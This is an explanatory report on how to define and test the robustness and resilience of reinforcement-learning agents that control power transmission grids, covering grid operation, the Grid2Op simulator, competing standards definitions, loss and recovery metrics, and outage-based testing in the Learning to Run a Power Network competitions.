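# Defining and testing robustness and resilience for machine-learning agents that control power grids

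## How transmission grids are operated and what a learned agent does

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to towns and factories. Engineers in a control room monitor it continuously and step in when part of it comes under strain. In 2019 the French grid operator RTE opened a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, and researchers have since trained many machine-learning programs to do part of the engineers' work. Such a program, called an agent, reads the state of the grid and chooses or recommends a control action.

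An agent that performs well on ordinary days may perform badly after a storm, with faulty meter readings, or while a substation is under repair. Robustness is, roughly, how well its performance holds up during a stated set of disturbances. Resilience is how far performance falls after a disturbance, how long it stays low and how fully it recovers. Both differ from the security of the grid itself, because a lightly loaded grid will usually stay secure with a poor agent or none, and no agent can keep a grid secure once it has lost too many lines.

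### Lines, limits and cascades

Current heats a line in proportion to the square of the current (P = I²R, where P is the heating power, I is the current and R is the line's resistance). Transmission grids run at 100,000 volts or more because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. An overloaded line expands as it heats and sags towards the trees and the ground. Its thermal limit is the most current it can carry continuously without danger or damage, and this limit varies with wind and air temperature. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a primer for the competitions, traces the 2003 blackout in North America to lines that sagged until current jumped to the ground.

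Operators also hold the voltage near its nominal value and keep generation equal to consumption at every moment. Most learned agents deal only with the thermal limits.

Power spreads over all the paths between generators and consumers, with more of it on the paths of lower resistance, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. When a line drops out, customers go on drawing the same power, and the flow on that line moves to the others. One of them may then exceed its limit. If it stays overloaded too long, protective equipment disconnects it automatically, and its flow moves to the remaining lines. Engineers call a series of such disconnections a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout. A modest overload usually takes a few minutes to trip a line, which gives the operator time to act.

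A contingency is the unexpected loss of a component such as a line or a generator. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits both in its present state and after the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each with a limit of 100 megawatts and each carrying 60. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other must carry 120, so the grid already breaks the N-1 rule. The operator has to reduce the total to 100 or make another path available before a failure occurs. Control-room software therefore calculates the flows that would follow each loss on a list of possible ones. The rule also applies during planned maintenance, when a line is already out of service.

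### The operator's remedies

Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies for an overload from cheapest to most expensive: switching a line in or out, splitting or joining the busbars of a substation, redispatch, and cutting off customers. Redispatch means instructing some generators to produce more than planned and others less. Operators can similarly curtail wind and solar plants, which means ordering them to produce less than the weather allows. Both measures cost money, since the operator must pay for more expensive fuel or compensate the owners.

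A substation is where lines, generators and loads meet, and a busbar is the heavy conductor inside it to which they connect. When they all share one busbar, the substation works as a single junction. If the operator moves some of them to a second, separate busbar, the substation becomes two junctions, and power can no longer cross from one to the other inside it. The grid's topology is the pattern of all these connections, together with which lines are in service. Changing the topology changes the paths available to power, and therefore the flows on the lines.

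Such changes cost little because the switches are already installed and can be operated remotely. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) write in *Power Grid Topology Control* that circuit breakers often last for tens of thousands of operations. But Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark designed with grid operators, report some debate about how often a component can switch without wear. A breaker that operates once an hour performs 8,760 operations a year, so an agent that switches constantly would cause costly wear.

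The difficulty is the number of choices. With two busbars, each of the k elements in a substation can go on either one. That gives 2^k arrangements, or half as many once one allows for the fact that swapping the two busbars changes nothing. One substation in a standard 118-substation test grid has 17 elements and so 2^16, or 65,536, arrangements. Grid2Op's *Introduction*, part of the documentation of the open-source simulator in which most of these agents train, has approximate counts for whole grids:

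| Substations | Lines | All topologies | Topology actions if only one substation may change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 31,320 | 117 |
| 14 | 20 | 1.4 billion | 179 |
| 36 | 59 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 66,811 |
| 118 | 186 | 3.9 × 10^76 | 72,150 |

Every entry in the last column needs its own calculation of the flows. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes simulating every action on a large network as computationally prohibitive. Checking each of the 72,150 actions against the loss of each of the 186 lines would take 13.4 million calculations, and a plan of two successive actions has about five billion variants. Exact optimisation methods do not remove the difficulty. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) note that the full problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method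 solves every case without the computing time growing extremely fast as the grid grows. Operators rely on experience and a small set of familiar switching actions. Learned agents are an attempt to search more widely in the same few minutes.

### A worked example

*Power Grid 101*, a Grid2Op tutorial, uses an example grid with five substations, numbered 0 to 4, eight lines, generators at 0 and 1, and loads at 0, 3 and 4. The line between 0 and 3 disconnects while carrying about 116 amperes, 73% of its limit. In the next step, the current rises by 28 amperes on each of the two lines that connect 0 to 3 through 4. It also rises by 27 amperes on the line between 0 and 2, which takes that line from about 88% of its limit to 100%.

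The tutorial fixes the overload at substation 2, where four lines meet: one from substation 0, one from substation 1, and two parallel lines from substation 3. Its code moves the line from 0 and one of the lines from 3 to the second busbar and leaves the other two on the first. This splits substation 2 into two junctions with two lines each. Substations 0 and 3 now have three separate routes between them, one through substation 4 and one through each half of substation 2, and the current divides among them in new proportions. This removes the overload without creating another.

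A person picked that switch, but an agent would have to find it among the 117 in the table's first row. The relief also doesn't guarantee that the grid now meets the N-1 rule. With three routes in place, losing one more line would cut nobody off, but checking whether the remaining lines could carry the flow requires a new calculation for each possible loss.

### One five-minute decision

A control room starts with meter readings of voltages, power flows and switch positions. The readings contain small errors and occasional large ones, and some are missing because there is no meter or a message fails to arrive. State estimation software combines them into one consistent estimate of the grid's state. It looks for the set of voltages across the grid that best fits all the readings, usually by minimising the sum of squared differences between each reading and the value those voltages imply, with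 more weight on the more accurate meters. There are normally more readings than unknowns, so a badly wrong reading tends to stand out and the software can discard it.

Grid2Op has no such stage in its standard sequence. A solver computes the flows, and Grid2Op passes the results straight to the agent. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that earlier agents for power system operation assumed clean measurements.

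The agent receives an observation, which is a long list of numbers. It includes the output of each generator, the demand of each load, and the loading of each line, which is the flow divided by the thermal limit, so a line at its limit has a loading of 1.0. It also includes the topology, which takes 57 entries on the 14-substation grid, one for each end of the 20 lines, one for each of the 6 generators, and one for each of the 11 loads. The observation does not include future demand.

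The agent then chooses an action, most often to do nothing. Nearly all the competition agents that van der Sar and colleagues survey have a hand-written rule that leaves the grid alone until some line passes a threshold; in *RL2Grid* the threshold is 95% of the line's limit. Once a line passes the threshold, a neural network ranks the possible actions. Many agents then simulate the top few and take the one that gives the lowest maximum line loading. A "learned" agent is therefore usually a combination of a neural network, hand-written rules and simulation, and its test results reflect all three. On the 14-substation grid, adding just the do-nothing rule raised the share of a month that one standard learning algorithm survived from 74% to 99%.

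The simulator then computes the new grid state by applying the action, moving the clock forward five minutes, loading the new demand and generation, and solving for the flows. If a line has been over its limit for too long, or is too far over it, the simulator disconnects that line and solves again, repeating until no more lines trip. A whole cascade can therefore happen within one step, before the agent can intervene.

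Along with the new state comes a reward, a number that scores the step. Marchesini and colleagues add up three weighted terms:

R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost

The first reward term is a fixed amount for each step the grid stays up. The second rises with the spare capacity on the lines and falls with overloads and disconnections. The third is a penalty for the cost of redispatch and for energy lost as heat. The designer chooses the weights, so a high reward shows only that the agent does well under those weights.

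### How an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, the agent improves by trial and error. Its first actions are mostly arbitrary, and training adjusts its neural network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of γ^t·r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action that relieves a line now but causes trouble an hour later therefore scores worse than one that relieves it without the later trouble. Training takes place in simulation because the agent's errors would black out real customers.

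In imitation learning, a network learns from examples rather than trial and error, reproducing the choices of a teacher that is either a person or a slower program. Developers often combine it with reinforcement learning, and *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* described both approaches at the start of the competitions. According to van der Sar and colleagues, one prize-winning agent of 2020 began with a program that searched the whole set of actions and kept the 208 it found useful. A network learned to imitate choices from that shortlist, and the developers then refined it with reinforcement learning. Such shortlists are common and make training feasible, but the agent cannot take an action outside its list, even if an unusual outage calls for one.

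### A Grid2Op episode and its limits

An episode is one continuous run of the simulator. In *RL2Grid* it covers a month, about 8,600 steps; in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) it usually covers several days. Demand and generation follow a prepared time series. Under the defaults in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line trips after two steps above its limit and stays disconnected for ten steps. The same defaults let the agent change one substation and one line per step. Some versions add planned maintenance, and some add an opponent, a part of the simulation that disconnects lines without warning.

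The episode ends early if a load or a generator loses its connection, if the grid breaks into separate pieces, or if the solver finds no physically possible state. The survival rate is the share of the full period that passes before then. In *RL2Grid*, a rate of 1 means the grid survived a full month. The rate doesn't measure how close the lines are to their limits, so an agent that holds every line at 99% of its limit for a month scores the same as one that keeps ample room to spare. A grid may also survive for a long time without any action, so the rate means little without the do-nothing baseline, which is the result on the same episodes when no one acts. Without an opponent, the rules only require the grid to be secure in its present state, so an agent can get a perfect score even if the grid broke the N-1 rule throughout.

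The simulator leaves out a good deal more:

- Voltage control and the balance of generation and load are largely the simulator's job, not the agent's. Protective equipment that acts within milliseconds is outside its scope.
- The time series are realistic but synthetic, and the benchmark grids stop at 118 substations, whereas a national grid can have thousands.
- Real substations may have five or six busbars, and often a given element cannot connect to every one of them.
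- Cutting off a few customers to save the rest is a last resort in a control room. In Grid2Op it normally ends the episode, so a partial blackout counts as a total one. From version 1.11.0 users can let the episode continue, as Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* records, but the option is off by default.

Grid2Op's own documentation carries the disclaimer that it is a research testbed without trials in production.

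### Recommending and acting

Grid2Op tests an agent by carrying out any legal action it picks, but in a control room the agent may only recommend actions. In *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*, written for an EU-funded project, Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) plan for both systems that work jointly with human operators and autonomous systems under human supervision.

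A bad action changes the grid at once, whereas a bad recommendation does harm only if the operator accepts it or spends time on it that was needed to relieve an overloaded line. But a good recommendation helps only if the operator trusts it in time, and survival rates from simulation are calculated as if this always happens. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 competition, which partly addressed this problem by letting agents raise a limited number of alarms when they needed an operator's help. A later version uses more specific warnings. At each step, the agent can flag any line whose loss it estimates would bring the grid down within a set time, which is an hour in the documentation's example. If the opponent then removes a line and the grid fails within that time, the agent scores +2 if it had flagged the line and −10 if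 it had not.

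## Writing the definition: robustness, resilience and how they differ

Power engineers and AI researchers define robustness and resilience differently, and both sets of definitions apply to an agent that controls a grid. If a line fails and performance doesn't drop, that counts as robustness under one published definition, resilience under another and security under a third. A claim that an agent is robust or resilient therefore means little without a chosen definition and the details that definition leaves open, such as which outages count.

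### Reliability, security and resilience of a grid

Reliability is the broadest of the power engineers' terms. IEEE, the engineering association, defines it as the probability of a power system's "satisfactory operation over the long run". Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, in *Power System Resilience*, compare the wording of five organisations and divide reliability into adequacy and security. A grid is adequate if it has enough generation and line capacity to meet demand, allowing for ordinary outages, and secure if it can get through a sudden disturbance. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, defines security as "the ability of the power system to withstand disturbances". The standards body IEC defines it as the ability to "tolerate a credible event without loss of load".

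Operators decide which contingencies are credible, usually by the N-1 rule, and call the grid secure if it would stay within its limits after each one. Security is therefore a yes-or-no property, with the same limits for every contingency on the list.

Storms and cyberattacks can take out several components at once and so fall outside the list. Securing a grid against every such combination would cost too much, so engineers accept that it will degrade and try to limit how far and for how long, which is the idea behind resilience. Ciapessoni and colleagues collected 13 definitions of resilience. Eleven stress fast recovery, and only four restrict the term to extraordinary events.

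FERC's *Grid Reliability and Resilience Pricing* (2018), an order from the US energy regulator, proposed defining grid resilience as the ability to withstand disruptive events and limit their "magnitude and/or duration", including the ability to "anticipate, absorb, adapt to, and/or rapidly recover from" them. An IEEE task force used the same wording a few months later. An older definition by a US advisory council is almost identical but does not mention withstanding events. According to TAPS (2020), a group of utilities, FERC was still considering its wording in 2020. TAPS also pointed out that the definition covered more than FERC's authority over reliability.

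CIGRE's own definition also omits "withstand". It defines resilience as the ability to "limit the extent, severity and duration of system degradation" after an extreme event. Ciapessoni and colleagues, who present this definition, argue that "withstand" describes security. They also replace FERC's "magnitude" with "extent" and "severity", to distinguish severe damage in a small area, as from a tornado, from moderate damage over a large one, as from wet snow. They keep resilience separate from the means of achieving it, such as preparation and rapid recovery. This separation is useful for agents because, under a definition that lists the means, a developer would get credit for having a recovery procedure whether or not it works. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, has adopted CIGRE's wording.

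Taft (2017), in *Electric Grid Resilience and Reliability for Grid Architecture*, a report for the US Department of Energy, takes nearly the opposite view. Taft defines resilience as the "ability to withstand grid stress events without suffering operational compromise", or to degrade gracefully. Everything after a sustained outage begins, including recovery, counts as reliability. Taft argues that the length of an outage does not measure the grid itself, because it also depends on the utility's repair work and on which storms struck that year, so the same grid would get different scores in different years.

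The argument also applies to agents, since a survival rate from mild episodes is not comparable with one from harsh episodes. But it doesn't justify leaving recovery out of the definition when the test is a simulation, because the tester can replay exactly the same disturbances for every agent, which is impossible with a real year of storms.

### Robustness in power engineering

Power engineers have no comparable set of official definitions for robustness. Hamon, Elfving and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the robustness of the Nordic grid in *Robustness indicators for power systems*, a study for the Swedish energy research organisation Energiforsk. They found that the field has no agreed definition of robustness and borrowed one from risk management, the "ability to absorb shocks and continue operating". They then developed their indicators under the established headings of security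 and power quality.

In their account, robustness is part of both security, where it concerns credible contingencies, and resilience, where it concerns extreme events. IEEE likewise explains security in terms of the "robustness of the system to imminent disturbances", while an American earthquake engineering centre lists robustness as one of four components of resilience, along with redundancy, resourcefulness and rapidity. Ciapessoni and colleagues advise against using the word in a definition of resilience because it is already used to describe security.

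"The agent makes the grid more robust" could mean that the grid meets the N-1 rule more often, or that it loses less supply in a storm. An agent could easily do one without the other, because keeping spare capacity for any single outage doesn't prepare the grid for five outages at once.

### Definitions for AI systems

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define both terms in their joint general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. Robustness is the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", and resilience is the "ability of a system to recover operational condition quickly following an incident". *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a list of terms for one of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's working groups, includes both definitions alongside the wording of related standards.

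Under this vocabulary, robustness means withstanding disruption and resilience means recovering from it. The phrase "any circumstances" includes the loss of every line at once. No agent could maintain its performance then, so nobody can pass or even run the test that the definition literally describes. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, keeps the phrase but replaces "performance" with "functional correctness", according to the software-quality site arc42. This change matters for a grid agent because a correct recommendation that arrives ten minutes late would pass on correctness but fail on most measures of performance.

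According to NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate traits of trustworthy AI. The framework puts robustness under the first and defines it as maintaining performance under "a variety of circumstances". It puts resilience under the second and uses the term both for withstanding unexpected events and for returning to normal function after them, so a developer could cite NIST for either meaning of resilience.

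*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) cites a joint European Union and United States AI terminology for a definition of resilience as the ability of an AI system to prepare for, adapt to and rapidly recover from perturbations. However, the contents list of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* has no entry for robustness or resilience.

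ISO and IEC also define resilience differently across their own standards. Their draft standard 9837 on systems resilience (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines it as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity". This definition covers both withstanding adversity and recovering from it, whereas the one in ISO/IEC 22989 covers only recovery. The finished version of 9837 (ISO/IEC, 2026) applies to human-created systems in general, so it covers both a grid and an agent.

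The two terms also overlap in European law. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the robustness and cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act as requiring "resilience against performance disruptions".

### Stability, sensitivity and reachability

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which deals with mathematical proofs about neural networks, is the most detailed AI standard on the subject. It replaces "any circumstances" with a domain, a set of possible inputs that the developer describes by clear limits, and treats robustness as inseparable from that domain. For a grid agent, the domain might be every observation with total demand between 200 and 400 megawatts and at most one line out of service. The standard then defines four properties.

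Stability is the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed". If every flow reading on the grid shifts by 1%, a stable agent still picks the same action.

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. A note in the published standard states that a more sensitive network is less likely to respond to informative changes. The note is probably an error, because it contradicts the definition and the draft of the same standard (ISO/IEC, 2022) states the opposite.

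Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. For instance, it could show that one substation's load reading influences the agent's choices more than any other input.

Reachability concerns whether an agent can reach a given set of states in its environment. On a power grid, the states of interest are the failed ones. Proving that the agent cannot reach them from a particular starting point would be a very strong safety result.

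Such properties can be local or global. A local property concerns inputs near one example, such as a recorded observation with each reading varied by up to 2%. A global property concerns every valid input. ISO/IEC notes that global properties are easier to write where inputs have a physical meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. Grid readings have a physical meaning, so a developer can say which voltages and flows are possible. Even a property that is easy to write may be very hard to prove for a large network.

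Stability is the easiest of the four to measure, but also the easiest to misread. An agent that never acts is perfectly stable because its output never changes, but its performance only equals the do-nothing baseline. Another agent may switch between two actions that relieve a line equally well, which makes it unstable without performing any worse. The right action can also change abruptly. If an agent follows the common rule of acting only once a line passes 95% of its limit, readings of 94.9% and 95.1% should produce different outputs. The 2022 draft allows for this by recommending stability criteria where the expected answer is known to be similar across the domain.

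Tjhay and colleagues adapt these properties to grid agents. They change the data that an agent receives, but not the simulated grid, and count how often the agent's action differs from the one it would have taken with correct data. They use this count and a score for how similar the two actions are to measure stability. For reachability, they count the steps before the grid fails. They also compare total reward with and without the false data. This comparison is needed because, under one type of false data, the agent changed some of its actions but earned over 20% more reward per action than it did with correct data.

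Their results are averages over 35 episodes, which is evidence about a sample. The 2022 draft requires a stability criterion to hold throughout the domain, not just on a test set. ISO/IEC states that statistics can demonstrate robustness but that proving it takes formal analysis. A draft third part of the series, on statistical methods, defines stability differently, as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Under that definition a system is either stable or not, whereas in the second part stability is a matter of degree. A report that an agent is "stable under ISO/IEC 24029" should therefore state which part it used and whether stability was proved formally or assessed statistically.

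### Where the definitions conflict

Most of the disagreement comes down to the names for two abilities: withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it.

| Source | Applies to | Term for withstanding | Term for recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC | Grids | Resilience | Resilience |
| CIGRE, in Ciapessoni and colleagues | Grids | Security | Resilience |
| Taft | Grids | Resilience | Reliability |
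| Hamon and colleagues | Grids | Robustness, within security and within resilience | Resilience |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI systems | Robustness | Resilience |
| NIST | AI systems | Robustness or resilience | Resilience |
| ISO/IEC 9837, draft | Human-created systems | Resilience | Resilience |
| Tjhay and colleagues | Grid agents | Robustness | Resilience |

Hamon and colleagues treat robustness as part of resilience, and SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an article in a systems engineering encyclopedia, lists it among the means of achieving resilience. On this view, a resilient agent would normally be robust as well. ISO/IEC 22989 and Tjhay and colleagues treat the two as separate properties, so an agent can have either without the other. An agent that collapses and recovers within minutes has shown no resilience under Taft's definition, but would be a clear example of it under ISO/IEC 22989.

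The division in ISO/IEC 22989 between withstanding and recovering is the most practical for testing an agent, because the two need different measurements and a developer may have to improve them in different ways. But if resilience means only quick recovery, an agent that collapses completely and returns in five minutes counts as more resilient than one whose performance dips slightly for ten. The definition must therefore also count how far performance falls, as it does for CIGRE and in the measurements of Tjhay and colleagues. Robustness and resilience then overlap, because a smaller fall improves both. An agent whose performance never falls in a test has shown robustness to those disturbances, but the test provides no evidence about its recovery.

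### Five choices that complete a definition

Even with the words settled, none of these definitions is ready to use in a test. The author still has to make five choices.

A definition should specify whose performance counts, which could be that of the agent alone, the agent with its safeguards, or the grid. Safeguards include the simulation that checks an action beforehand and the operator who can refuse it. The definition should also specify whether these safeguards receive the same faulty data as the agent. A simulation given correct data in a test will catch mistakes that it would miss in a control room, where its data may be faulty too. Taft illustrates how much the choice of whose performance counts matters with protection schemes that automatically disconnect a group of customers to keep the rest of the grid stable. This is a failure for those customers but a successful adaptation for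 the transmission grid.

The author must also list the disturbances, with their sizes and durations, because "line outages" could mean the loss of one line for an hour or of three lines for a week. It is best to describe disturbances by their cause, for example by naming the lost lines. CIGRE instead classifies an event as extreme by its impact, measured partly by the number of customers who lose supply. This becomes circular when applied to an agent, because an outage the agent handles so well that nobody loses supply may no longer count as extreme, and the success drops out of the record.

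The choice of performance measure also matters. The same two agents can rank differently on survival rate, reward, highest line loading and energy not supplied, partly because survival rate does not measure spare capacity and reward depends on the weights its designer chose. Ciapessoni and colleagues similarly distinguish the resilience of a grid's equipment, described by the number of damaged lines over time, from the resilience of its service, described by the energy not supplied.

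The next part of the definition is the tolerable loss. Several of the 13 definitions collected by Ciapessoni and colleagues mention an acceptable level of degradation or a target level of performance, but leave the user to set it. Without a number, testers can use a definition to rank two agents but not to decide whether either one passes.

The last choice is the time period, meaning how long the test runs after the disturbance and when the recovery clock starts. PSERC, a US power engineering research centre, defines resilience partly as a return to the earlier condition "when the disturbance is removed". An operator may care more about what happens while a power line is still out, which could be weeks. The difference is especially large for faulty data. If performance returns to normal only because a broken meter starts working again, the agent itself has not recovered.

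### Robustness as a bound on loss

With those choices made, robustness becomes a short mathematical statement. Let D be the set of disturbances, J(0) the performance without any disturbance, and J(d) the performance on the same episodes with disturbance d. The loss is

L(d) = J(0) − J(d)

and ε is the largest tolerable loss. In the worst-case form, an agent is robust over D if

L(d) ≤ ε for every d in D.

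In the average form, each disturbance has a probability p(d), and the agent is robust if

Σ p(d)·L(d) ≤ ε.

Average and worst-case loss can lead to opposite results. Suppose an agent on the 118-substation test grid is tested on the outage of each of the grid's 186 lines in turn. The loss is zero in 185 cases, and in the remaining one the grid fails immediately, for a loss of 100%. If all the outages are equally likely, the average loss is 100/186, or about 0.5%. With a tolerance of 5%, the agent passes on average loss but fails on worst-case loss.

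The average form suits costs that add up over a year, such as redispatch. It depends on the probabilities of the cases in D, which are hard to estimate for rare events and have no clear meaning for a deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses which line to attack. The worst-case form needs no probabilities and is closer to the N-1 rule, which must hold for the loss of any single component. But if D includes even one case that no agent can handle, every agent fails, so D must have limits. The phrase "any circumstances" in ISO/IEC 22989 amounts to a worst-case definition with no limits on D.

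An agent that is robust in the worst case over a set of disturbances is also robust in the worst case over any subset. An average over the full set gives no such guarantee. The agent above has a tiny average loss over all lines, but for an operator who cares about the one critical line, the loss is total.

A percentage loss also needs a positive starting value. Rewards can be zero or negative, and a "20% fall" from a reward of −10 has no clear meaning. In such cases the author should report the loss in the original units or use the survival rate, which always lies between 0 and 1.

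A complete statement might read: "With its simulation check active and receiving the same data, the agent keeps the average monthly survival rate on the 14-substation grid within 5 percentage points of its undisturbed value when any single line is lost for up to four hours." This statement uses an average over months and a worst case over lines. Combining the two is common and sound, provided the statement makes clear where each applies.

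### Resilience as the shape of a curve

A single score for the whole episode cannot show recovery, because a long, shallow dip in performance and a short, deep one may produce the same total. Measuring resilience requires plotting performance over time, from the start of the disturbance to the end of the test, and comparing that curve with the one for the same episode without the disturbance.

A resilience requirement limits one or more features of the gap between the two curves: its greatest depth, how long it exceeds the tolerable loss, its size at the end of the test, and its total area, which is the loss integrated over the test. For example, performance may fall by at most 30%, must be back within 5% of normal after an hour, and must stay there. Formulas for recovery need more care than this example because real curves are noisy and can dip several times.

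### Two agents compared

Suppose the same disturbance hits two agents. Agent A immediately loses 10% of its performance, stays there for ten hours, then returns to normal. Agent B immediately loses 60% and recovers at a steady rate over half an hour.

The area for A is a rectangle, 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 hours of full performance. The area for B is a triangle, ½ × 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.15 hours, which is much smaller even though B's performance drops much further. If performance is the share of a 1,000-megawatt demand that the grid supplies, A leaves 1,000 megawatt-hours unserved and B leaves 150.

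The other features depend on choices that are easy to overlook:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum drop | 10% | 60% | A |
| Area over ten hours | 1.0 | 0.15 | B |
| Area over the first hour | 0.10 | 0.15 | A |
| Time with a loss above 5% | 10 hours | 27.5 minutes | B |
| Time with a loss above 15% | None | 22.5 minutes | A |

Stopping the test after one hour reverses the result on area, and stopping it after an hour and a half makes the two areas equal. Raising the tolerable loss from 5% to 15% reverses the result on duration. A developer who chose these settings after seeing the results could make either agent score better.

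Now suppose that any loss above 50% triggers a blackout. B's loss starts at 60% and shrinks by 2 percentage points a minute, so it stays above 50% for the first five minutes, which is one step in Grid2Op. The blackout happens in that step and prevents the recovery on which the figure of 0.15 was based. If supply stays off for the rest of the ten hours, B's true area is 10, ten times that of A.

The area is therefore a fair way to compare agents only while both keep the grid away from any point where it can't recover. Grids have such points because an overloaded line can trip and start a cascade. A sound definition first limits the maximum drop, then compares areas only among agents that stay within that limit. The limit has to come from the physics of the particular grid, since B's smooth curve doesn't show where it lies.

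### Fragile agents in resilient grids

A resilient grid can contain a fragile agent, so a grid operator might object that the agent's own robustness doesn't matter, since customers only need the grid to stay up. Suppose the two parallel lines that illustrated the N-1 rule, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry only 40 megawatts each. If one fails, the other carries 80, and nobody has to do anything. An agent that responds to the failure with useless recommendations will still have a perfect survival rate.

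Conversely, the grid can be fragile even if the agent always makes the best possible choice. At the original 60 megawatts each, the loss of one line overloads the other. If the power has no other path and no generator can change its output, no agent can remove that overload without cutting off customers.

The objection holds for one grid at one level of demand, but not when demand grows. If each line carries 55 megawatts, losing one leaves 110 on the other, and the operator then depends on an agent whose good record came entirely from spare capacity. A fragile agent can also use up that capacity itself. If a false reading leads it to disconnect one of the lines carrying 40 megawatts, the other carries 80, which is within its limit. Customers notice nothing, but the next failure cuts them off. Ciapessoni and colleagues mention that an operator may already regard a state as severe if supply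 is normal but a single further failure could bring the system down. Checking the N-1 rule at each step would detect this state, but measuring the survival rate would not.

To separate the agent's effect from the grid's, a tester can run the same disturbed episodes three times: with the agent, with no action, and with the best controller available, such as a slow exhaustive search. Suppose the survival rate is 100% without disturbances. With them, it is 65% for the agent, 40% for no action and 70% for the search. The agent's rate fell by 35 points but is still 25 points higher than with no action. At least 5 of the 35 lost points were avoidable, since the search avoided them. The true figure may be higher, because a large grid has too many plans to search them all, so a better controller might exist. If all three runs give 100%, as they would on the lines carrying 40 megawatts, the disturbances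 were too mild to distinguish a fragile agent from a sound one.

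## Testing against line outages the agent cannot foresee

A tester can take lines out of service in a simulation in four main ways: scheduling maintenance, having an opponent pick lines at random, training an opponent to find the agent's weaknesses, or removing every line in turn. These methods differ in how much warning the agent gets and in which outages they cover, so a good result under one may be weak evidence of how the agent would perform under another.

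### Scheduled maintenance

During simulated maintenance, a line goes out of service at a planned time, and the agent cannot reconnect it until the work ends. In the RL2Grid benchmark of Marchesini and colleagues, the observation includes the time until the next maintenance and how long it will last, so the agent can prepare, for instance by shifting power away from the line. A high survival rate in such a test is evidence that the agent can run a weakened grid when it has notice, but not that it can cope with an outage it cannot foresee.

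A test of surprise outages should still include maintenance. If a second line fails while the first is under repair, the agent has to operate the grid without both lines, possibly in a topology that did not appear in its training.

### Random opponents

The designer of an opponent decides which lines it may disconnect, how many at once, how often and for how long. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), Omnes, Marot and Donnot describe the opponent they built for that year's Learning to Run a Power Network competition. It disconnected one line for four hours at a random time in each 24-hour period. To keep the task from becoming too hard, the designers limited it to ten lines, all of which also had scheduled maintenance.

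The opponent's choice depended on how busy the lines were. The chance of picking line i was proportional to

ρ_i / α_i

where ρ_i is the line's present loading and α_i is its average loading over time. Suppose there are only two lines to choose from. Line A has a loading of 0.6 now and 0.4 on average, a ratio of 1.5. Line B has a loading of 0.8 both now and on average, a ratio of 1. The opponent picks A 60% of the time, although B carries more relative to its limit. Without the division by the average, it would keep disconnecting the few lines that are always busy.

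A good result against such an opponent is evidence of good average performance under that pattern of outages, but weaker evidence for other patterns, partly because an agent can adapt to the one it faces. If the opponent causes exactly one outage a day, for example, an agent can learn that no other attack will follow that day. For the 2021 competition, Marot and colleagues made the opponent less predictable. It caused an average of one outage a day, at irregular times and for two to eight hours, but still removed only one line at a time from the same ten.

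The opponent can also make comparisons between agents unfair, because it is more likely to disconnect heavily loaded lines, and the loading depends on what the agent has done so far. In 2021 every agent faced outages at the same times and for the same durations, but not necessarily on the same lines, so part of the difference between two scores could come from different outages. A tester who mainly wants to compare agents can avoid this by fixing the sequence of lines in advance, but the opponent then no longer responds to the state of the grid.

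### The robustness track of 2020

The 2020 competition had a robustness track and a separate track on changing shares of renewable energy. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the robustness track reused the grid of a competition held earlier that year and added the opponent. The grid had 36 substations and was about a third of the 118-substation test grid. It also had 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

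*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition whose organisers tested each agent on 24 hidden one-week scenarios, two for each month of the year. In each, an immediate blackout scored −100, matching the result of doing nothing scored 0, and completing the week scored 80. An agent could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs, but none did. The final score was the average over the 24 weeks, so a score of 59 does not mean that the grid survived 59% of the time.

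A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with a score of 59.26, followed by Huawei with 46.89 and a third team with 44.62. Baidu's agent chose from a shortlist of 1,000 actions. Its developers first trained the neural network conventionally and then improved it with an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the network and keeps those that raise the score. The evolutionary stage added about ten points.

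All of the top ten agents simulated candidate actions before choosing one, and the fifth-placed entry, which scored 41.38, was a hand-written program that relied on simulation, so the competition was not a clear victory for learning. One team repeatedly tuned its agent on the validation scenarios and scored about ten points lower on the hidden test scenarios. A developer's own score on familiar outages may be too high because of the same kind of tuning.

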